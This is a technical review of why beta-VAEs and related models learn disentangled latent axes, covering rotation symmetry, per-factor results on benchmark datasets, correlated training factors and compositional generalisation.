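With correlated noise, the beta-VAE scored little better than a plain autoencoder, and its decoder was almost as badly aligned as a random decoder, which scored 1.86. Penalising information is therefore not enough to align the axes, although the original motivation for the beta-VAE might suggest that it is. Among repeated runs of the ordinary beta-VAE, those with better alignment tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

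The comparison supports the mechanism, but a score of 0.33 is far from 1, and the spread between runs is large. The effect was clearer on artificial data with two factors and a linear map to three dimensions, where the beta-VAE scored 0.99 and the version with correlated noise scored 0.71. With a nonlinear map to six dimensions, the scores were 0.73 and 0.42.

### When two factors matter equally

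The mechanism works only if some factors affect the image more than others. If two columns are perpendicular and have the same length, any rotation of the two latent dimensions gives another perpendicular pair with the same lengths. The noise error is then the same at every angle, so the axes are arbitrary.

Rolínek and colleagues created this situation with points spread evenly over a square, which they mapped linearly into three-dimensional space. The two factors were the positions along the square's sides. They trained a linear beta-VAE four times, and its axes ended up at a different angle each time. When they stretched one side to 1.2 times the length of the other, the average disentanglement score rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and at 1.5 times it reached 0.98.

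Linear ICA could have found the sides of the original square because the two factors are independent and non-Gaussian. PCA and the linear beta-VAE both fail because a square has the same variance in every direction. Rolínek and colleagues conclude that the beta-VAE responds to sources of variance rather than to statistical independence.

A nonlinear model can favour separating horizontal and vertical position in dSprites even when it gives them equal capacity, as the model of Burgess and colleagues did. The positions are spread evenly over the canvas, while the KL term pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, which is densest in the middle. If the codes follow that distribution, one unit in the latent space moves a shape further near the centre of the canvas than near an edge. For a shape close to the right edge and halfway up, the vertical dimension therefore has a stronger effect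 than the horizontal one, which breaks the tie between them.

We can check this with the white square and its entangled code, before the final step that makes the numbers uniform. Suppose moving the square a small distance changes the image by the same amount in any direction. At position (0.84, 0.50), the two entangled dimensions move the square in directions 117 degrees apart, and their smallest noise error is about 12% higher than that of separate horizontal and vertical dimensions. At the centre of the canvas, the two errors are equal. The preference for separate dimensions is much weaker here than in the example with three outputs, where rotating by 45 degrees more than doubled the error.

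Another way to break the tie is to change the distribution that the codes should match. Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that the positions in dSprites fill a square. A distribution flatter than the normal fits this square best when the latent axes run along its sides. A distribution with a sharp peak and heavy tails, such as the Laplace, fits better when the axes run along the diagonals. The designer's choice of distribution can therefore favour either pair of axes.

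### Do rotations matter in practice?

Researchers have disagreed about whether a VAE is really indifferent to rotation. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, analysed the beta-VAE with a standard normal target and a Gaussian encoder. They showed that, apart from a change of scale, raising $\beta$ amounts to adding a reward for noisier codes:

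$$\frac{\beta - 1}{2}\,\log \lvert S(x) \rvert,$$

where $S(x)$ is the covariance matrix of the noise for image $x$. The determinant $\lvert S(x) \rvert$ measures the squared volume of the cloud, up to a constant, and rotation does not change it. They conclude that the objective doesn't encourage meaningful axes any more than an arbitrary rotation of them. To remove the symmetry, they recommend changing the target distribution.

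Michlo, Klein and James cite this result in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) when they write that VAEs with "diagonal priors" are rotationally invariant. The *prior* is the distribution that the codes should match. They argue that a VAE learns the distances between images as measured by the reconstruction loss, and that any rotation of the mean codes preserves these distances. They therefore attribute disentanglement to an accidental match between the data and the reconstruction loss. In their view, the KL term only makes disentanglement possible, by forcing the clouds to overlap.

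The conflict with Rolínek and colleagues comes from different assumptions about the encoder. The formula of Mathieu and colleagues allows $S(x)$ to be any covariance matrix, so the encoder can rotate its clouds along with its mean codes. Rolínek and colleagues study encoders that can only output diagonal matrices. Rotating the standard normal prior has no effect because it is round, but the cloud for a single image is usually longer in some directions than in others, so rotating it changes its covariance. Michlo and colleagues are right that rotation preserves the distances between mean codes, but the loss also depends on the noise around those codes.

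The experimental evidence favours Rolínek and colleagues. Allowing correlated noise lowered the score on dSprites from 0.33 to 0.12, which should not have happened if rotation made no difference in practice. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, tested the question more directly by training small VAEs many times on artificial data and measuring the angle between the true and learned axes. With diagonal noise, the runs with the best values of the objective agreed on a single solution, apart from the order and sign of the axes. Runs with worse values need not agree, so a different random seed can still lead to different axes.

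This is compatible with Michlo and colleagues' main point about data. Independent noise explains why the axes follow the directions of variance in pixel space, but the data and the reconstruction loss determine those directions. When the variances are equal, the best clouds are round, and the rotational symmetry that Mathieu and colleagues describe returns.

### More recent analyses

Later work has made the argument more exact. In a revised version of his paper from April 2026, Allen starts from an equation that holds whenever the encoder's noise is at its best setting:

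$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}J - (x - \mathrm{Dec}(z))^{\top} H\big].$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the noise covariance for image $x$, $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, $H$ contains its second derivatives, and the average is over the image's cloud of codes. If $\Sigma_x$ is diagonal, the average on the right must be diagonal too. The matrix $J^{\top}J$ is diagonal exactly when the columns of $J$ are perpendicular, so the equation links independent noise to perpendicular directions. A larger $\beta$ widens the clouds, so this constraint applies over a larger region of the latent space.

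The equation only constrains the sum of two terms, averaged over a cloud of points, so the terms could in principle cancel each other out. To derive disentanglement from it, Allen also assumes that each term is diagonal at every point.

He also proves that perpendicular columns are not enough for disentanglement as he defines it, which requires the density of the generated data to split into one independent factor per latent dimension. How strongly each latent dimension changes the image must also not depend on the other dimensions. Describing a ball's position by its distance and angle from the centre of a field fails this second condition. The two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions, but changing the angle by one degree moves it further when it is far from the centre.

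Perpendicular directions seem to matter more than the VAE's limited capacity, although that limit helps produce them. Simon and colleagues trained normalizing flows to favour such directions without any penalty on information.

The preference for perpendicular directions can also lead to wrong answers. Stühmer and colleagues tested it on a linear problem with three true components whose directions were not perpendicular, and started training from the true solution. With $\beta = 1$, the model moved the components closer to perpendicular. With $\beta = 5$, it removed one component and made the other two perpendicular. Stühmer and colleagues call this result disentangled, but argue that it leads to an incorrect interpretation of the data.

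## Which properties separate cleanly, and which stay unclear?

Colour usually separates well, but shape is among the worst-separated properties on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. Size separates well on some datasets and poorly on others. Position and camera angle often separate better than shape, although published traversals can give the impression that only colour, size and shape separate cleanly.

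### dSprites

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, compared the beta-VAE with their own FactorVAE, which adds a penalty for statistical dependence between latent dimensions. In the best run of each method, single dimensions controlled horizontal position, vertical position and size. Both methods, especially the beta-VAE, had difficulty separating rotation from shape, and neither captured shape reliably.

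Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, measured this factor by factor. They matched each factor with a different latent dimension and checked how often that dimension alone gave the factor's correct value. They then trained small networks to predict the factor from the whole code, and from the code without the matched dimension. Averaged over five beta-VAEs, the accuracies on dSprites were:

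| Factor | Guessing | Matched dimension alone | Whole code | Whole code without matched dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 3% | 34% | 91% | 19% |
| Vertical position | 3% | 36% | 92% | 21% |
| Size | 17% | 40% | 99% | 60% |
| Shape | 33% | 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Rotation | 2.5% | 7% | 65% | 49% |

Each position has 32 possible values, and an answer that is one step off counts as wrong, so 34% is better than it looks. The factors differ more clearly in the last column, where removing a factor's matched dimension removes most of the code's information about position but almost none about shape. The code therefore contains the shape almost perfectly but spreads it over several dimensions.

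The matching procedure exaggerates this somewhat. In one of the beta-VAEs that Mahon and colleagues plotted, the same dimension was the most informative about both rotation and shape. Two factors can't share a dimension under their rules, so they matched shape to the next most informative dimension. The results are also less clear with MIG, where size and shape together averaged 0.13, compared with 0.09 for all five factors.

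The models were also weak. Mahon and colleagues used a software library's default settings, and their beta-VAEs averaged a MIG of only 0.06 on 3D Shapes, where Zietlow and colleagues measured 0.60. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between dimensions as FactorVAE does, is a better method, but it helped with only some factors. Its matched dimensions gave the correct position about 70% of the time, and the correct shape still only 50% of the time.

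Shape can separate from the other properties. Burgess and colleagues trained a beta-VAE on a coloured version of dSprites and slowly raised how much information the code could carry. In their published traversals, vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation each had a dimension, and colour had three. However, they judged this by eye, and the figure shows only one model.

### 3D Shapes, Cars3D and MPI3D

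In Kim and Mnih's experiments on 3D Shapes, the best beta-VAE and the best FactorVAE both separated all six factors. But traversals from many random seeds showed that both methods had trouble separating shape from size. Mahon and colleagues also found a beta-VAE in which a single dimension was the most informative about both size and shape, and a beta-TCVAE in which size overlapped with object colour.

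The camera angle often separates more cleanly. *Variance Constrained Autoencoding* (2020) compared FactorVAE with a new method, and both captured the camera angle, wall colour and floor colour. But *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) shows traversals of another method, QLAE, in which one dimension changes both the camera angle and the object's shape.

The choice of labels in Cars3D can hide a success. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) lists the dataset's three labelled factors as 183 car models, 4 camera elevations and 24 viewing angles around the car. The cars also differ in colour, but *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) points out that colour is not labelled, so a model that gives it its own dimension gets no credit. *DisDiff* (2023), which separates factors with an image-generating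 diffusion model, names five learned parts of the code on Cars3D as viewing angle, grey, car colour, "None" and "None". Two of the three meaningful names concern colour, and neither the car model nor the elevation appears.

Size and shape are among the properties that stay unclear on MPI3D, a dataset in which a robot arm holds a small object. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the object's shape was sometimes hard to make out in the reconstructions, while the other factors were clearly visible. Scores from Mahon and colleagues fit this. Their β-VAEs had an average MIG of 0.104 over all factors but only 0.023 for size and shape, and β-TCVAE scored 0.171 and 0.030.

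### Perceived distance and the order of learning

Michlo and colleagues explain much of this with *perceived distance*, which is how far apart two images are according to the reconstruction loss:

$$d(x_a, x_b) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}(x_a, x_b).$$

This is the loss that results when noise in the code makes the decoder draw one image in place of the other.

We can calculate the distance between two images of a white square, 10 pixels wide, on a black canvas of 64 × 64 pixels, if the loss is the average squared error per pixel. Moving the square one pixel sideways changes 20 of the 4,096 pixels, so the distance is 0.005. Moving it five pixels gives 0.024. At ten pixels the old and new squares no longer overlap, so the distance reaches 0.049 and stays there if the square moves further. Making the square two pixels wider and taller gives 0.011, and a quarter turn gives 0.

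To compare factors, Michlo and colleagues drew at least 50,000 image pairs for each factor, with the two images differing only in that factor, and averaged the distances across pairs.

| Dataset | Average perceived distance for each factor | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | horizontal position 0.058, vertical position 0.057, size 0.025, shape 0.022, rotation 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 3D Shapes | wall colour 0.112, floor colour 0.109, object colour 0.042, shape 0.021, size 0.018, camera angle 0.012 | 0.243 |
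| Cars3D | viewing angle 0.036, car model 0.035, elevation 0.017 | 0.052 |
| SmallNORB | lighting 0.053, category 0.011, rotation 0.009, individual toy 0.007, elevation 0.003 | 0.054 |

(In a second set of dSprites averages in the same paper, vertical position comes out slightly ahead of horizontal, so the order of those two means little.)

Leaving a factor with a large average distance out of the code causes large reconstruction errors, so a VAE should learn that factor early. On dSprites, this predicts that a VAE learns position first, then size, shape and rotation. Burgess and colleagues had found the same order in 2018 when they gradually raised the capacity of their simplified model. Their beta-VAE, trained only on images of coloured dSprites, also used the most information for position, followed by size, shape and rotation.

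The agreement is good, but it covers only one dataset, and Michlo and colleagues knew the order before they calculated the averages. The averages also depend on how widely each factor varies in a dataset. The camera in 3D Shapes turns only from −30 to 30 degrees, and a wider range would probably move camera angle up the list.

A model does not always cleanly separate the factors it learns early. The camera angle has the smallest average distance in 3D Shapes, yet it often gets its own dimension, while shape and size have larger distances and mix. Part of the reason may be that the averages are per pixel value, whereas the loss usually adds up all the values in an image. A colour image in 3D Shapes has 12,288 values and a dSprites image has 4,096. Changing the camera angle therefore adds about 143 to the summed error on average, compared with about 70 for changing the rotation in dSprites,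 so the camera angle is still worth encoding.

It may also matter which pixels a factor changes. When a ball grows, pixels just outside its outline take on the ball's colour. When the ball becomes a cube, many of the same pixels change in the same way. Size and shape therefore change the image in overlapping directions, and a VAE that favours perpendicular directions may mix them. Wall and floor colour mostly change different pixels, so their directions are almost perpendicular in every image. This would explain why a model can separate two colours with nearly equal perceived distances but not size and shape. None of the experiments above tested this explanation directly, though it follows from the mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues described.

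### Do the position axes follow the edges of the image?

Horizontal and vertical position separate at least roughly in the published traversals. The models of Burgess and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih each have one dimension that moves the shape sideways and another that moves it up and down. But this is judged by eye, and a slight tilt would be hard to see. If the axes were 10 degrees off, a shape that moved ten pixels sideways would rise by less than two.

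The two positions matter about equally to the reconstruction, so this alignment probably depends on the weak preference from fitting a square of positions to a round normal distribution.

Horizontal and vertical position did not separate cleanly in the five FactorVAEs that Mahon and colleagues trained on dSprites. Their matched dimensions predicted horizontal position correctly 12% of the time and vertical position 14% of the time, while the whole code predicted each about 76% of the time. Tilted axes would produce this pattern, but so would a code that spreads position over three or four dimensions, and we can't tell which occurred from these accuracies.

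### Four reasons why a factor stays unclear

A factor can stay unclear because it changes few pixels, its values have no consistent order in pixel distance, it is circular or symmetric, or it is categorical.

If a factor changes few pixels, encoding it may raise the penalty on information by more than it lowers the reconstruction error, so the model may leave it out. Kim and Mnih show a beta-VAE on dSprites that used only three dimensions, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and did not encode rotation. It still scored 100% on an older disentanglement test by Higgins and colleagues, with shape excluded, because the test's classifier could identify rotation by elimination. Models can encode such factors when the penalty on information is weaker. On images of chairs, the beta-VAE learned dimensions for viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest. Chen and colleagues found two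 more with β-TCVAE, which penalises information less: the chair's material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs. They describe both as more subtle than the other four.

The order of a factor's values matters because a VAE gives similar images nearby codes. This works well when neighbouring values of a factor also produce similar images. dSprites has this property because its makers chose steps for each factor that change as few pixels as possible (*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, 2016).

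Michlo and colleagues found that the pixel distances between Cars3D images suggest a different order from the labels. Two cars with neighbouring labels may look nothing like each other, and a car seen from the left has much the same outline as one seen from the right. The researchers think this mismatch may explain why models tend to score worse on Cars3D. They also measured distances inside a trained beta-VAE, between the mean codes, between the latent distributions and between the reconstructions. All three followed the pixel distances, so the model had learned an order different from the one in the labels. On XYSquares, a dataset they built to make pixel-based losses fail, there is no order to learn because all the values of a factor are equally far apart in pixel distance.

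A circular factor does not fit on a line without a jump. To see why, suppose a continuous encoder assigns the number $f(\theta)$ to an object turned by the angle $\theta$, and let

$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180^\circ).$$

After half a turn, $g$ has the same size but the opposite sign, so it must be zero at some angle in between. At that angle, the object and its half-turned version get the same number. A single continuous number therefore cannot give every angle in a full circle a different value.

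Hue is circular too, but in 3D Shapes this seems to do little harm. The dataset has only ten hues, so a model can put the jump in the gap between two of them, where there are no images. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) describes the labels as ten values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, which also treats the colour circle as a line. The camera angle in 3D Shapes doesn't have this problem because it covers only 60 degrees.

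Rotation in dSprites covers the full circle, and symmetry makes it even harder to separate. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after half a turn, and a heart only after a full turn. During a full rotation, a code that follows the image would therefore go around four times for a square, twice for an ellipse and once for a heart. Because the effect of rotation depends on the shape, a model may encode the two together, and Kim and Mnih found these two factors mixed. *DAReN* (2021), which combines disentanglement with visual reasoning puzzles, leaves out the rotation of dSprites because of these symmetries.

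The values of a property such as shape have no natural order. If a square, an ellipse and a heart looked equally different from each other, they would form an equilateral triangle, which does not fit on a line. In general, $n$ categories at equal distances need $n - 1$ dimensions, so the 183 car models could need up to 182. Real categories are not exactly equally far apart, but a single axis still has to put one of the three shapes between the other two.

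Kim and Mnih write that learning discrete factors, such as shape, would require a latent variable with separate categories. They tried one in InfoWGAN-GP, a different kind of model that trains an image generator against a second network. They gave it one variable with three categories, for the three shapes in dSprites, and four continuous variables for the other factors. The model separated only size, and it put some information about position into the three categories. Kim and Mnih suspect that their choice of architecture may be partly responsible, so the result does not show that categorical variables can't work.

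A method can also let a factor have several dimensions. *DOT-VAE* (2022) does this and reports almost perfect traversals on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Some of its disentanglement scores were lower than the traversals suggested, probably because those scores are designed for one dimension per factor.

Most unclear factors have more than one of these problems. In dSprites, rotation changes few pixels and is both circular and symmetric. Shape is categorical and changes only slightly more pixels than rotation. The benchmarks were not designed to vary these properties separately, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributes.

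### Faces and chairs

Researchers name the dimensions of a face model by looking at its traversals. Kim and Mnih did this for models of chairs, computer-generated faces and CelebA. The dimensions looked sensible, but Kim and Mnih warn that this is little evidence of how robust the method is.

Chen and colleagues report the most named attributes. Their β-TCVAE discovered 15 in CelebA without labels, including baldness, face width and gender. The gender dimension in the beta-VAE also changed irrelevant features such as face width, while the one in β-TCVAE was more specific to gender. When they moved the dimensions well beyond their usual range, the β-TCVAE faces still looked meaningful, which they took to suggest that the model can generate rare combinations, such as bald women or women with moustaches. Such faces are better evidence of separation than those from an ordinary traversal, because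 a model that had only learned which features occur together would have trouble producing them.

Readers can't tell from a count of 15 names how many other dimensions carried information that nobody could name. Burgess and colleagues gave their own CelebA model 32 latent dimensions, so 15 names would cover less than half of a code that size, although some of the remaining dimensions might be unused. The two "None" entries in *DisDiff* are helpful because they show where naming failed. Even a smooth traversal can be hard to name. When Burgess and colleagues trained a model on chairs, each dimension seemed to change one or a few recognisable features, such as the viewing angle or the style of the legs, but they found it unclear what the axes should correspond to.

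CelebA comes with labels for 40 attributes of each face, such as glasses, hair colour and smiling. *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes that the dataset was not designed for disentanglement but that these attributes still allow some testing on realistic images. None of the labels covers head direction, so the head-angle dimension that Higgins and colleagues found has no matching label.

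Datasets with complete labels therefore remain the standard test. In 2026, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* still evaluated disentanglement on Cars3D and 3D Shapes. It used ten random seeds for each setting and used the labels only for scoring.

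## How do the training data change the axes?

Labelled datasets also let researchers change the training data and measure how the axes change. Rolínek and colleagues argued that a VAE aligns its axes with local directions of variance in pixel space. If so, small changes to the pixels should be able to rotate the axes even when every factor stays the same. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes.

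### Small changes to the pixels

Since the same beta-VAE separates the factors with some random seeds and mixes them with others, a small push might be enough to make the entangled outcome win. To find the right push, Zietlow and colleagues let a network learn it:

1. They trained several beta-VAEs on the original images and picked the ones with the highest and lowest MIG.
2. They froze the encoders of both models, so each image kept one disentangled code and one entangled code.
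3. They trained another network to draw a faint pattern on each image, based on the image's true factor values. The two decoders learned to rebuild the changed image from their codes, and the pattern network learned to make this easy for the entangled model and hard for the disentangled one.
4. They added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on it from scratch.

The pattern network minimised the difference between the two reconstruction losses,

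$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}^{\mathrm{ent}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}^{\mathrm{dis}}.$$

Both codes contain enough information to rebuild the original images, but they distribute their noise differently. If the entangled code stores some blend of wall colour and camera angle very precisely, a pattern that depends on this blend is easy to rebuild from it. The disentangled code stores the blend less precisely, so its decoder makes larger errors in rebuilding the pattern.

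The patterns changed pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by up to about 0.175 on 3D Shapes and 0.1 on dSprites. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same size. The table shows the average MIG over ten random seeds.

| Method | 3D Shapes: original | Learned patterns | Random noise | dSprites: original | Learned patterns | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
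| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On 3D Shapes, the patterns lowered the beta-VAE's score almost to that of a plain autoencoder (0.06), while random noise did not lower it. The effect therefore depended on the structure of the change rather than its size.

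The last two rows help to narrow down the cause, because SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both use information about how factors change over time, which the other methods lack. SlowVAE is a VAE built on the assumption that few factors change from one moment to the next, and it provably identifies the factors under this assumption, yet its score still fell sharply. PCL, which is not a VAE, learns its representation by logistic regression without reconstructing pixels, and its score barely changed. Information about time was therefore not enough to prevent the drop in a model with a VAE loss.

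The results on dSprites are less clear. Random noise alone lowered the beta-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the learned patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides the less important factors, such as rotation, because dSprites images vary little to begin with. The noise control on 3D Shapes also looks less convincing with other scores. The beta-VAE's DCI disentanglement fell from 0.73 on the original images to 0.56 with noise and 0.43 with the learned patterns.

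Retuning the methods did not help much. A much stronger information penalty raised some scores, but only once the models had started to shut down dimensions they needed. Zietlow and colleagues excluded runs with fewer active dimensions than factors.

The main limit of this experiment is that the patterns were designed to attack VAEs. The pattern network received the true factors and two trained VAEs, and no camera would produce such patterns by chance. The experiment shows that a VAE's axes can depend on faint details of the images, but not how often real images contain details that disrupt those axes. Nobody designed patterns to attack PCL, so it may have a weakness of its own despite its stable scores.

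### When two factors vary together

The learned patterns left the factors independent, but factors in real data are often correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a model trained on photographs of people might encode both as a single "size" dimension.

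The same can happen in the room of 3D Shapes if large objects tend to be red. Let $a$ be size and $b$ redness, both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. A VAE tries to match its codes to independent standard normal variables. A code with one dimension for $a$ and one for $b$ can't do this, because the two dimensions are correlated. But the following code matches exactly:

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{0.4}}.$$

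The divisors give both numbers a variance of 1, and their covariance is zero because $a$ and $b$ have equal variances. The first dimension runs from "small and not red" to "large and red". The second measures how far an object departs from this pattern. The disentangled code differs from the target distribution by $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.8^2) \approx 0.51$ nats. If we drew its two numbers independently and decoded them, we would also get far too many large objects that aren't red.

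Träuble and colleagues proved a general version of this in terms of likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data, which the ordinary VAE loss approximates. If the model's target distribution has independent dimensions but the true factors are dependent, an entangled model can reach the best possible likelihood and a disentangled one cannot. In Theorem 1, the factors are independent and the entangled and disentangled solutions have equal likelihood, so a small preference elsewhere in the method can decide between them. When the factors are dependent, that preference has to outweigh the higher likelihood of the entangled solution.

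To find out whether it can, Träuble and colleagues made versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew training images with probability

$$p(a,b) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. They trained six VAE methods with six settings and five random seeds each, which gives 180 models per dataset and correlation strength.

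They scored each pair of factors by how strongly the two depend on the same latent dimensions. For object size and camera angle in 3D Shapes, the averages were as follows. (The correlation coefficients in the second column follow from the formula and the number of values each factor has.)

| $\sigma$ | Correlation | Entanglement of size and camera angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
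| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.2 had little effect, but a correlation of about 0.5 caused clear mixing. All six methods were affected. The score for object colour and object size, the "large and red" case, was 0.29 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 0.28 at $\sigma = 0.4$, compared with 0.07 for the other pairs. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets. On dSprites, the score for rotation and horizontal position rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and on MPI3D, the score for the two joint angles rose from 0.16 to 0.20.

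The learned axes often looked like $u$ and $v$. In the most disentangled of the 180 models trained on the data with the strongest correlation between size and camera angle, one dimension changed both factors along the line where most of the data lay, and another changed them in the perpendicular direction. The model separated all the other factors well.

The usual disentanglement scores can miss the mixing of factors that are correlated in the training data. Träuble and colleagues found that these scores, averaged over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. When they computed the scores for only the two correlated factors, DCI disentanglement revealed the mixing, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none.

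Average DCI disentanglement scores fall when more factors are correlated in the training data. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, correlated one, two or three pairs of factors, or one factor with all the others, and measured the scores on test images without correlations. The last column of this table shows the scores with HFS, a remedy they proposed.

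| Correlations in 3D Shapes during training | Beta-VAE | Beta-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all others | 0.38 | 0.64 |

One correlated pair did not change the beta-VAE's average on 3D Shapes, consistent with the earlier finding. But on dSprites, one pair lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.10.

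### Repairing the correlated axes

HFS replaces the assumption that factors are independent with a weaker one, that every combination of their values is possible. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. During training, HFS takes a batch of codes and, for each pair of latent dimensions, forms every combination of a value from one and a value from the other. It then finds the combination furthest from its nearest real code and penalizes that distance.

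The penalty is high for the mixed axes $u$ and $v$ if size and redness each have a limited range. The highest value of $u$ then occurs only when an object is as large and as red as possible, and $v$ is then zero, so no image has an extreme value of both $u$ and $v$. Separate axes for size and redness avoid the penalty, as long as the data contain a few small red objects and a few large objects of other colours.

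When correlations are very strong, some combinations of factor values may never appear in the data. Roth and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$ for the correlated pairs, which makes the most unusual combinations about $e^{50}$ times rarer than the most typical ones. No dataset would contain an example of such a rare combination. This may be why HFS recovered only part of the loss when three pairs were correlated.

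Labels can also correct the axes after training. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted size and camera angle from a trained model's two entangled dimensions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma = 0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma = 0.4$. Another 900 labels gave little improvement. A linear regression can fail, however, if the mixing involves more than two dimensions or if a factor has no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked even better and often gave perfect scores, although the pairs also followed the correlation.

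Labels for every factor don't help if the method also minimises the information shared between the parts of the code. If size and redness have a correlation of 0.8, two numbers that encode them correctly must also have a correlation of 0.8, so they can't be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) makes this point and proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. It reports that the resulting codes remain disentangled when the correlations change.

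### Combinations that never occur in training

A model with mixed axes can still handle unfamiliar images. Träuble and colleagues gave their best model images with combinations of object size and camera angle that were absent from its training data, and it reconstructed them. The codes for size and camera angle formed a slanted grid in the latent space, and the new images extended this grid in the expected way. This evidence comes from a visual check of a few examples.

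Other experiments had less encouraging results. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed three kinds of images from the training data and then asked VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs to reconstruct them. For dSprites, the conditions were:

- **One small region missing.** They divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them. The models never saw ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner of the canvas.
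- **A whole range missing.** They removed every square on the right half of the canvas. The models saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **Values missing.** They removed every shape on the right half, so the models had to extrapolate to new positions.

All the models succeeded in the first condition and failed in the other two. When a square appeared on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen there. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not generalise better on dSprites or 3D Shapes. A decoder given the true factors, a perfectly disentangled code, also failed to draw the missing combinations.

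Montero and colleagues then tried a task that requires a model to recombine factors. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The model learned highly disentangled codes, but the pattern of failures stayed the same. When one small region was missing from the training data, the reconstruction loss was 37 on training images and 14 on the missing ones. The corresponding losses were 50 and 346 when a range was missing, and 32 and more than 19,000 when values were missing.

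These results don't show whether the errors come from the encoder or the decoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined where the encoder places the missing combinations. Their models had cleanly separated axes for shape and position on the training images, but the codes for squares on the right were shifted towards those of combinations from the training data. The encoders made similar errors even when they were trained with labels to output the true factors directly. An axis that tracks shape on the training data therefore need not track it for new combinations, and a disentanglement score computed on familiar combinations can't show whether it does.

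The failures depend on whether the factors jointly determine the same pixels. When Montero and colleagues removed some combinations of floor and wall colour from 3D Shapes, the models handled the missing combinations well. The models also handled new combinations of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. In both cases, the two factors control different pixels. By contrast, shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, as do shape and object colour. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive.

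In a simpler experiment, every image contains a circle, and the training set has no circles in the middle of the canvas. The encoder still places the missing circles correctly. But it fails when the dataset has just two shapes, triangles and squares, and only the squares are missing from the middle. CascadeVAE, which has separate categorical variables, also failed on dSprites, so shape may not be difficult just because it is categorical.

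Träuble and colleagues' model did better, possibly because the new images combined familiar sizes with familiar camera angles, and no shape appeared in a place or colour that was new for that shape.

Later work has revised part of this finding. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested Slot Attention, a method that represents each object in an image separately. It succeeded in conditions with a missing range, where the VAEs had failed, but it still had trouble with shapes at new rotations. The harder cases were still open in August 2026, when *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) described the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear, and focused on interacting factors because existing methods struggle with them.

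### From simulated to real images

The look of the images can also change while a dataset's factors and their combinations stay the same. MPI3D allows a direct test of this change because its two simulated versions and its real photographs share the same factors. The experiments in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* covered 270 models: six methods, five settings, three random seeds and the three versions of the dataset.

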